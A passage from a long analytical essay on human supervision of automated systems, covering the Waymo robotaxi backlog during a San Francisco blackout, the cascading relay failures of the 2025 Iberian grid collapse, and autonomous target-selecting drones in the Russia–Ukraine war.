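Waymo said its cars could still ask for help during the blackout, but the requests formed a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small and had not yet adapted them to the fleet's current size. Experts had at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile phone network and left the cars unable to reach anyone.

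Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, had already reached a similar conclusion. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and told reporters that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

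In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests for help can cause even longer delays than a shortage of staff would. He was speculating, and wrote most of the piece before Waymo had explained the backlog. But he also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the second car in a line gets its answer first, it still can't move, so an agent has to release the cars in the right order. This is difficult when the system treats each car as independent.

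### The staffing arithmetic

The work arriving at a remote assistance centre is a simple product:

load = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time

If the handling time is in hours, the load is the number of agents who would be constantly busy. In this invented example, a company has 800 cars on the road and 10 agents. Each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so the agents can answer 1,200 requests an hour.

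| Invented example | Ordinary evening | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car per hour of driving | 0.5 | 10 |
| Requests per hour if no car had to wait | 400 | 8,000 |
| Requests the 10 agents can answer per hour | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Share of capacity needed | 33% | 667% |
| Agents needed to keep up | 4 | 67 |

On an ordinary evening, the company looks overstaffed. If requests arrive at random, only about one in 400 comes in when all ten agents are busy. Demand could almost triple before the agents fell behind.

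In the blackout, each car requests help after every six minutes of driving. The queue eventually levels off because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. The agents release 20 cars a minute, and each drives for six minutes before it stops again, so once the queue has levelled off, about 120 cars are moving at any moment. The other 680 are standing still, and each waits for about 34 minutes.

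Hiring 67 agents would solve the problem, but they would be busy only 5% of the time on ordinary evenings, and no company would want to pay for that. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests instead, which is much cheaper. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. This works because the requests share a cause, so one person can answer the same question for the whole fleet. However, some cars will cross dark intersections without the human check that Waymo once thought prudent.

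Waymo has disclosed that on 17 February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. At the invented 30 seconds per request, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour. That would just cover 829 cars making ten requests each, but only if every agent could take such requests and no car in any other city needed help. In fact, some of the 70 belong to a team that handles collisions and talks to the police.

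The ratio also dates from two months after the blackout, so it does not show how many people were on duty that evening. Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet at a city hearing on 2 March, according to SFCTA. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff help cars, and all seven refused to say. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can work out how close they are to their limit.

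Markey's office focused more on transmission delay and criticised Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, whose connection takes 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second may matter for a car in a hazardous situation, but it made no difference on 20 December, when cars stood still for minutes.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a name for the number of robots that one person can control at the same time: fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper, proposed a formula for it:

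fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot works effectively after a person has given it an instruction. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the robot. An ordinary car needs steering almost constantly, so the two times are nearly equal and a driver can manage one car. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so one person can look after many of them.

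In the invented example, a car on an ordinary evening drives for two hours between requests, and each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, so the fan-out is 240. In the blackout the car drives for only six minutes between requests, and the fan-out drops to 12. Ten agents can then keep 120 cars moving, which matches the earlier figure. Each agent can support only a twentieth as many cars as on an ordinary evening, even though the agents are just as quick and the cars drive just as well.

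Even 240 is too optimistic, because the formula uses averages and doesn't account for when requests arrive. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) describes an early version as an upper bound for one operator controlling independent vehicles of the same kind. Independence is a reasonable assumption on most days. A delivery van that makes one car request help doesn't affect cars in other districts, so requests are spread out. The load becomes steadier as the fleet grows, and a growing company may sensibly give each agent more cars.

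A blackout breaks that assumption. The cars run the same software and encounter the same dark traffic signals, so a situation that makes one car request help is likely to make the others request it too. Suppose one agent handles 240 cars that each send one request every two hours, which is exactly the load the formula allows. If all 240 requests arrive in the same minute, the last car waits two hours for an answer.

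*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) shows mathematically that when requests come in large batches, a service can keep people waiting even if its staff are idle much of the time. To keep the chance of a wait low, the number of staff has to grow in direct proportion to batch size. A robotaxi company that doubles its fleet in a city therefore needs about twice as many agents for a blackout, even if an ordinary day requires far fewer.

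There are other reasons to distrust a high fan-out. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has to decide which one needs attention and work out what it was doing. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues tested the two most common models against a new one and found that both common models overestimate how many robots people can handle.

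### When stopping is no longer safe

Stopping is a good fallback for a single car. A stationary car can't run anyone over, other drivers can usually get round it, and an agent will normally reply within seconds. Waiting for confirmation at a dark intersection was defensible, given what each car could detect.

When hundreds of cars stop at once, they block streets and delay ambulances, buses and the crews sent to retrieve the cars. They can also trigger more requests for help, because stationary cars create unusual traffic, which lowers the software's confidence. Each car's stop is safe only if few others are stopping nearby, and the software in each car does not account for that.

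The emergency hotline should have been a backup, since a firefighter could phone Waymo about a particular car. But Waymo told the city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. This was a correlated failure, in which the backup broke down for the same reason as the main system.

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state in which a car can safely end a trip it can't complete. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for this condition. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't is not yet safe and still depends on a person to rescue it. Aurora told Markey that if its driverless lorries get no answer to a request, they make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars likewise look for a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection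 to an agent. By Waymo's account, the problem on 20 December was slow answers, and its cars kept waiting for them.

### New rules and early suspensions

Waymo told the utilities commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. The company had already set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff could react sooner. The city disagreed and asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, also wanted extra permit requirements for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

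On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules it had been working on since 2024, partly to carry out an earlier state law. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area closed, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

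These rules address the hotline more directly than the backlog of requests from cars. The 30-second limit applies only to calls from firefighters and police, and the DMV's summary includes no minimum number of agents per car.

The new reporting duty has a similar gap. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must report each "immobilization" and whether it involved several of their cars at once. But a stop in a live lane counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. More than 96% of the long stops on 20 December ended when the cars eventually moved by themselves, so they would go unreported under that definition. The utilities commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports as confidential and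 the city cannot see them.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, and three days later the city's fireworks drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of battery. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, so some removals took three to four hours. The traffic lights were not the problem, so marking a blackout on the map would not have helped. Lurie then asked the state to make companies prove through testing that their cars can cope with large events.

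By November, Waymo was suspending service more readily. It halted its cars across the Bay Area during a storm on 18 November (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). On 22 November, the mayor announced that the company had agreed to pause in San Francisco from the next day, before heavy rain and exceptionally high tides arrived (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). An early pause takes the cars off the road while the streets are still clear, though it costs the company fares and leaves passengers to find another way home. But it depends on a forecast, and nobody can forecast an earthquake. After one, the cars would have to get out of the way without waiting for a reply to their requests for help, perhaps in streets already full of other stopped cars.

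## The 2025 Iberian blackout: automatic action faster than operators

Unlike the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco while waiting for a person's answer, much of the equipment on an electricity grid operates without human approval, because a fault can damage a transformer before anyone has read the alarm. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, such equipment disconnected wind and solar plants across Spain, and within half a minute mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power, affecting more than 50 million people.

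The devices involved in the blackout were conventional switches that open when a measurement exceeds a fixed threshold. AI did not cause the blackout, but each device was an autonomous system in the ICRC's wide sense of the term.

EU rules require a technical investigation of any blackout on this scale. The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E), the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by members from the Austrian and Hungarian operators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel also included people from Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid, and from the Spanish regulator. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing on the findings, states that the panel was to find technical causes and leave liability to the national authorities.

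### Operators and protective devices

A grid operator has to keep frequency and voltage close to fixed values. Frequency, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe, falls when demand exceeds generation. Voltage, nominally 400 kilovolts (kV) on Spain's largest lines, varies from place to place and needs local control.

Control-room staff act over minutes or hours. They schedule power stations, ask them to change their output, and connect or disconnect lines and other equipment. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) distinguishes these manual actions from automatic ones, such as a generator adjusting itself as the voltage changes.

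An overvoltage relay is a protective device whose only purpose is to save the equipment behind it. It measures the voltage at one point and disconnects a plant or transformer if the voltage stays above a threshold for longer than a set delay. The delay keeps the relay from reacting to a brief spike. Engineers choose both settings in advance, for example 440 kV and half a second. The relay has no information about the rest of the grid.

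The grid as a whole also has automatic defences. The main one is load shedding, which cuts off groups of customers when the frequency drops too far.

### Why losing a power station can raise the voltage

In Spain, the voltage rose when power stations disconnected because of reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between coils and capacitors in an alternating-current grid 100 times a second without doing useful work. By convention, coils consume reactive power and capacitors produce it. Consumption lowers the voltage and production raises it (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so a surplus in one region needs something nearby to absorb it.

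A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which hardly changes, and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current, which changes a lot. Suppose a busy line produces 80 units and consumes 80. If its current halves, its consumption drops to a quarter, or 20 units, and the surplus of 60 raises the voltage.

Power stations can absorb surplus reactive power. Conventional plants in Spain were supposed to adjust how much they absorbed to suit the grid's needs. Under the rules of the time, wind and solar plants instead absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, known as a fixed power factor. A solar plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 megawatts (MW) would absorb 10 units at 50 MW, regardless of the voltage.

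When such a plant disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines that carried its output become less loaded. Both effects raise the voltage, which brings the next plant's relay closer to tripping.

### The half-hour before the collapse

It was a sunny spring day, and wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, much of it in the south-west. Ten conventional plants were available to control the voltage, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant, according to Bialek. Red Eléctrica had asked another to connect, but it wasn't ready in time. The voltage had varied noticeably since mid-morning.

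At 12:03 the grid began to oscillate, with voltage, frequency and power swinging 0.63 times a second for about five minutes. The panel traced this to the controls of power converters in southern Spain. Power converters are the electronics that connect solar and wind plants to the grid. At 12:19 a slower, three-minute oscillation began, in which generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe.

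Under an agreed protocol, Spanish and French operators reduced Spain's exports to France and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a constant amount of power. Red Eléctrica reconnected ten lines. It also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

These measures stopped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. With more lines in service and fewer exports, each line carried less current and consumed less reactive power. By 12:32 the oscillations had ended, the voltage had settled below 420 kV, and everything was within its permitted range.

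### Eighty-four seconds

The megawatts below come from the panel's findings, as ENTSO-E and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* report them.

| Time | What happened | Lost generation or added demand |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units disconnect or reduce output, and demand on local networks rises | 525 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the plants behind it | 355 MW |
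| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the blackout is complete | |

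The losses before 12:33:19 add up to about 2,500 MW. During the first minute, large renewable plants also reduced their output by around 500 MW, which proportionally reduced the reactive power they absorbed. Spain's total demand was 25,638 MW, according to Digital Substation, so the grid had lost generation equal to about a tenth of demand when collapse became unavoidable.

Load shedding worked as designed but could not help. It was meant for a shortage of generation, when disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. In this case it disconnected customers whose equipment absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further. The investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout either.

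The lines to France also had protective devices, which disconnected them when the two sides fell out of step. This kept the disturbance from spreading across Europe, apart from a brief disruption in a small area of France near the Spanish border. The same design, a simple device acting instantly on local information, had let Spain's plants disconnect one after another.

European grid operators classify incidents by fixed criteria, one of which covers high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain the voltage stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to the panel's final report, so the overvoltage that caused the blackout was not classified as a voltage violation under that criterion.

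### Restoring the supply

After the grid collapsed, operators had time to make decisions again. Spain's operators brought in power from France and Morocco and used black-start plants, which can start without outside electricity. Several of these local restarts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to supply those regions from their neighbours. Voice communications broke down at generators and local network companies. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m., and Spain's at about 4 a.m.

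Some of the difficulty was predictable. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator, the CNMC, warned in October 2026 that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process. The expert panel wants realistic black-start tests every three years.

### What the panel found

The panel identified no single cause, but it found that many plants disconnected when the rules required them to stay connected. Some relays had thresholds below the required limits, and some acted without waiting for a voltage spike to pass. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its grid side was only 417.9 kV. The relay may have measured a higher voltage on the plants' side, since the panel found that some local networks behind the connection points controlled their voltage poorly.

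Spanish rules let the 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Even with correct settings, the margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage at which a generator was allowed to disconnect was therefore 5 kV at most and sometimes zero. Most of Europe keeps its grid below 420 kV.

Voltage control was also weak. Several large conventional generators met their required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty. The fixed power factor rule prevented renewable plants from responding to voltage. Portugal already required its larger renewable plants to help control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected until Spain's cascade was well under way.

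Shunt reactors could have absorbed some of the surplus. But only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. In France, Bialek notes, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More heavy spinning generators, which many commentators had called for, would not have kept Spain synchronized with the European grid.

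Some Spanish companies were slow to provide good data, and the panel couldn't establish the cause of most of the plant disconnections in the last second before 12:33:18. Overvoltage protection explains the disconnections in Granada and Badajoz, and probably much of the rest, but nobody has traced every disconnection to a particular relay.

### Local protection and a general collapse

A relay that disconnects a plant at high voltage protects the owner's equipment. This fallback, like a robotaxi's stop, is safe for everyone else only if few others do it at once. In Spain, each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained, making them more likely to disconnect too.

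Time was the first of the five conditions for supervision to fail. Nineteen seconds passed between the Granada and Badajoz disconnections, and about one second between Badajoz and the next group. Awareness would have failed too, because neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could see most of the rooftop solar systems that were switching themselves off.

People could therefore supervise the relays only beforehand. Engineers could have checked the thresholds and delays in the preceding years. The operator could have secured more plants for voltage control the day before, or connected more reactors in the minutes before 12:32, but the voltage was in its normal range, so there was no obvious reason to hurry.

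Most of the panel's recommendations concern this earlier work. The panel advises grid operators to verify protection settings and investigate each unexpected disconnection during normal operation, since a relay that acts too early then will do the same in a crisis. It also advises them to automate the shunt reactors, which gives more work to machines but is sensible when a person would act too late. All the recommendations are voluntary, although the panel urged regulators to back their rules with penalties and incentives.

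Within two months of the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) had itself called for a review of overvoltage settings. In October 2025 it began authorising renewable plants to control voltage. It has also run more conventional plants as a precaution, at a cost of €666 million by April 2026, according to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre nous expedients sancionadors a 35 empreses per l'apagada*.

Generating companies and Red Eléctrica still dispute who should have done the checking. The companies argue that Red Eléctrica knew about the voltage problems from earlier warnings, and Red Eléctrica blames plants that failed to absorb enough reactive power. In April 2026 the CNMC opened 20 proceedings against the operator and power companies, followed within days by another 35. It found signs that some breaches had lasted for long periods, but said that the proceedings did not in themselves assign the cause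 of the blackout, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Eléctrica* (2026). Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that the first penalties it has worked out are for minor infringements and are capped at €600,000, a small sum for a large power company. The more serious cases are still to come.

### What changes with learned systems

Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Direct control of the grid by AI is at an earlier stage. The German utility Stadtwerk am See has worked with researchers on prototype AI controllers for local networks that could reduce generation when lines are congested (NS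 Energy, *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability*).

The check that would have caught Spain's bad relay settings is much harder to carry out on a learned controller. An engineer can read a relay's threshold and delay, compare them with the rule, and test the relay by applying a voltage. A learned controller has no equivalent settings to read, and its response depends on so many inputs that tests can cover only some of the combinations. Retraining can change its behaviour, and if hundreds of plants run the same model, they may make the same mistake at the same time.

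Older equipment and trained controllers differ less than they seem to. Bialek points out that software in power converters already determines much of a modern grid's behaviour, and that engineers don't fully understand how thousands of converters interact. The 12:03 oscillation was an example. Fixed rules can also fail in a new situation, as load shedding did. But the April 2025 cascade was the first of its kind in Europe, so a controller trained on earlier European records would have had no example to learn from.

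A grid may also perform worse when only some of its operators use AI. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gradually increased the number of grid operators using AI. The grid as a whole began to perform worse, because operators without AI struggled to respond to unexpected actions by those with it. These were only simulations, but the pattern resembles Spain's, where decisions that suited each participant combined to harm the grid.

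### The guidance from CISA and its partners

The main official guidance on this subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a voluntary document that covers the use of AI in computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre led the work on it, with other American agencies and counterparts from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

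The agencies tell operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. They advise limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless there is a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They also say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Companies that use AI should record its inputs and outputs, define safe operating bounds, and set thresholds at which control reverts to conventional automation or to people. Staff should keep practising manual operation so that they can take over.

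This is good advice for slow decisions, such as approving a maintenance schedule, which a person has hours to question. But the agencies want a human in the loop partly because AI may be too slow for industrial control, and a person is far slower. A voltage controller that had to wait for approval on 28 April would have acted too late to be of much use.

Reverting to conventional automation is more promising at that speed, but it depends on that automation being sound. In Spain, control would have reverted to the relays that disconnected too early and the plants that could not respond to voltage. A company that adds AI to a plant still has to check the older devices that would take over from it.

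Human reviewers can also miss a danger even when their review is genuine. If, in the half-hour before the collapse, an AI adviser had recommended reconnecting lines and cutting exports to stop the oscillations, the operators would very likely have approved, since that was their own protocol.

### Testing the conditions for autonomy

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a scheme that allows for speed. Their paper is a conceptual argument about infrastructure, with no experiment, and it matches four kinds of oversight to different tasks:

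- Full automation, with the human out of the loop, suits routine operation and physical stabilisation in milliseconds. Their examples include preventing cascading electrical failures, provided that design and safeguards ensure safety.
- A human on the loop suits steady operation and predictive maintenance.
- A human in the loop suits decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service.
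- A "human in command" sets the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and makes the strategic choices in a crisis.

An operator can use several of these at once. The scheme fits much of what happened in Spain. The final cascade falls under full automation, while restoration took hours and needed people to approve each stage.

Sharma and Pursiainen also set conditions for greater autonomy, drawing on recent international standards. People must be able to monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time, and they must keep authority over decisions with serious consequences. We can test these conditions by imagining that a learned controller had been managing the voltage in south-west Spain.

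High-speed sensors on the grid recorded the cascade in detail, so instruments could have monitored it, but a person could not have followed the readings as they arrived. If the controller had alerted an operator when the Granada transformer disconnected, she would have had 22 seconds before Spain began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid. Even an alert at 12:32:20, when the voltage near Granada started to climb steeply, would have given her just under a minute to understand an event that nobody had seen before and choose a response.

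Interrupting the controller would have been possible but dangerous, because a grid cannot be stopped safely the way a car can be parked. Disconnecting the controller's plants would have added to the cascade. Freezing them at their last settings would have stopped them from responding to the voltage, which was the flaw in the fixed power factor rule.

Only another automatic device could have taken back control in time, because a person would have been too slow. That device could have been a simple voltage controller that engineers had already tested, or a reactor that connects by itself.

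The condition about serious consequences is the hardest to apply. Disconnecting 355 MW near Granada would normally be a minor event that the scheme would leave to a machine, but on 28 April it was an early step in the blackout of Spain and Portugal. An action's consequences can depend on what hundreds of other devices do in the next few seconds, so nobody can reliably decide in advance which such actions need approval.

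A strict reading of the conditions would rule out both a learned controller and ordinary relays at this speed. Under a looser, more practical reading, machines would monitor and take over during the event, while people would decide beforehand what the controller may do and remove it from service in calm conditions if it performed badly. This gives most of the work to the human in command. A voltage controller would need fixed limits on how far and how fast it may change a plant's output, plus a tested conventional device to take over when it reaches those limits. Engineers could also replay the recorded voltages of 28 April in a simulator to see how the controller responds, though a good result would reveal little about how it would handle a new kind of failure.

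## Drones that choose targets without a radio link

Russia and Ukraine have both tested drones that have no link to an operator after launch and whose software selects what to hit. An attack drone may fly for 20 minutes before it strikes, which is enough time to call it off, but an operator can't do that without a link. The collapse of the Spanish grid, by contrast, was too fast for anyone to stop.

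An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. The United States uses essentially this definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The definition depends on the weapon's function rather than its appearance. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones are not autonomous weapons and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, and the ICRC described the same unpredictability in landmines.

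Attack drones in Ukraine find their targets in four main ways.

| Guidance | Who selects the object to hit | Last chance to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | The pilot, during the flight | Just before impact, if the link holds |
| Fixed coordinates, no link | A planner, before launch | Launch |
| "Last-mile" guidance | The pilot, and software then steers the drone into it | When the link drops |
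| Onboard selection, no link | Software, from types of object set before launch | Launch |

Only the last of these is an autonomous weapon. With onboard selection, people choose a kind of object and a place to look for it, and the drone picks the specific target. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates without a link is just as unsupervised, and so is an artillery shell, but a person has chosen where it will hit.

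### Why both armies want onboard targeting

A remote pilot usually steers by radio while watching the drone's video. The other side jams the link by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Jamming works best at the end of an attack, when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to the defenders' equipment. Changing frequency helps only until the defenders adapt. In early July 2026, nearly all the Shahed-type long-range drones that Russia launched at Kyiv used a new band, apparently to stay ahead of Ukrainian jamming, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 2, 2026* (2026). Some pilots use a fibre-optic cable instead, which nobody can jam, but the drone has to unwind it as it flies, so the cable's length limits its range.

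Last-mile guidance replaces the operator only in the final part of an attack. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) reported in January that Ukrainian units had begun using jamming-resistant drones that complete an attack without the operator. A pilot still has to bring the drone within sight of its target.

Drone pilots are scarce and in great danger. Kramer (2026) describes them as prime targets in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and Ukraine's front-line units are at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength. About 200,000 Ukrainian soldiers are absent without leave. Russia has more people to draw on, but its budget data suggest that it recruited about a fifth fewer men in the first quarter of 2026 than a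 year earlier.

A piloted drone needs its pilot for the whole flight, so each pilot can fly only one at a time. If the drone needs no one after launch, a small crew can send as many as they can prepare and leave before the enemy finds them.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July, a group of about six Russian drones approached Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine close to the front. They were Molniyas, cheap mass-produced aircraft that resemble large model aeroplanes. People had programmed one of them to fly to a particular petrol station. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, its software was then supposed to find the exact target there by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

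According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building before reaching the tanks, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

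Nobody has published a recording of what the software did during the flight. The conclusion that it was selecting a target rests on several findings, some stronger than others.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no control antennas, and the group sent no radio signals | No pilot steered them by radio | They could have been flying to fixed coordinates |
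| They carried cameras and small Nvidia computers | They could analyse images on board | The same equipment can be used for navigation alone |
| The computer's memory held images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by landmarks | Navigation does not require choosing a target |
| Its code listed the types of object it was trained to attack | The software could select an aim point | It may not have selected one before it hit the wall |

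Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explicitly states the first of these reservations, and The Insider calls the missing antennas and the computers together "one indication" of autonomy. The code is the strongest evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian officials' account of it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the Times report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The reporters' photographs show two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in those photographs were its Jetson Orin model.

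The press accounts also differ slightly about where investigators recovered the computers. Tom's Hardware says they came from both this attack and intact test drones, while The Insider mentions only the wreckage of other drones. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, though it has also admitted to testing the same kind of technology. On this evidence, Russia has very probably been flying drones that can choose their own aim points, and the one that exploded on 6 July was probably among them.

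### A targeting choice and a navigation failure

Even if the official account is entirely right, the choice of target did not determine where the bomb went off, because the drone crashed on the way. An older drone flying the same route to fixed coordinates at the petrol station might well have hit the same wall. Better image recognition would not have saved the three people unless it had also recognised the building.

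Better navigation would not have made this a good attack either, because the drone would have struck propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, possibly killing more people. Under the laws of war, a petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. People chose those targets before the software made any decisions, and nobody outside Russia seems to know why.

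The missing radio link also meant that no pilot could watch the video and intervene. A pilot might have seen the building in time, or seen people beneath it and turned away, though he might also have carried on, since he would have had the same orders.

### Ukraine's own tests

The most serious claim about Ukraine concerns a 2024 test near Chasiv Yar. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to New Scientist at an embassy press event in June 2026. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator mode", with no connection and no video, to attack whatever they found. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the result was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

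The account of the test comes from one man, who makes and supplies such technology. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't. Ukrainian rules forbid drones to make the final decision to target people, although officials at the same event said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. A piloted drone that arrives later to inspect the site can find bodies and a burnt truck, but in a heavily contested area it may be hard to tell which weapon was responsible.

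Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, described a more recent programme in July. He said that Ukraine had used strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that selects targets without a radio connection. Kramer (2026) adds in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that the drone was not yet in mass production. The targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and nobody has reported any deaths. Fedorov was in a position to know about the test, but he also named the drone among the technologies he might work on at a private company.

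Ukraine also has an interceptor drone, Octopus, that can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. It is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, but its targets are unmanned and it operates under human supervision.

### Controls that remain without a link

When nobody can communicate with a weapon after launch, people can control it only through what they decide beforehand. They can test it, restrict its target types, search area and search time, and decide whether to launch it.

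A restriction on target type works best when an object's appearance shows its military purpose. A battle tank is a military target almost wherever it stands. A propane tank looks the same at an army depot and at a petrol station, so even software that recognises it perfectly can't determine whether attacking it is lawful. People are harder still, because a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target but may be wearing the same uniform as before. Kokhanovskyy's remark that "everything it sees will be killed" suggests that the drones at Chasiv Yar had hardly any restriction of this kind.

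Limiting the search area can make up for some of this, because a mistaken choice of object is much less likely to hurt a civilian if there are none in the area. But the limit works only if the drone navigates accurately, and jamming also disrupts satellite positioning, which is one reason to navigate by stored images. Limiting only the search area also doesn't protect people under the flight path, where the victims in Zaporizhzhia were.

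The commander's information gets older after launch. At 60 km/h, a drone takes 20 minutes to fly 20 km. A street that was empty in the last reconnaissance photograph may have a bus in it by then. If the drone then circles for half an hour looking for a target, the photograph will be at least 50 minutes old when the drone strikes.

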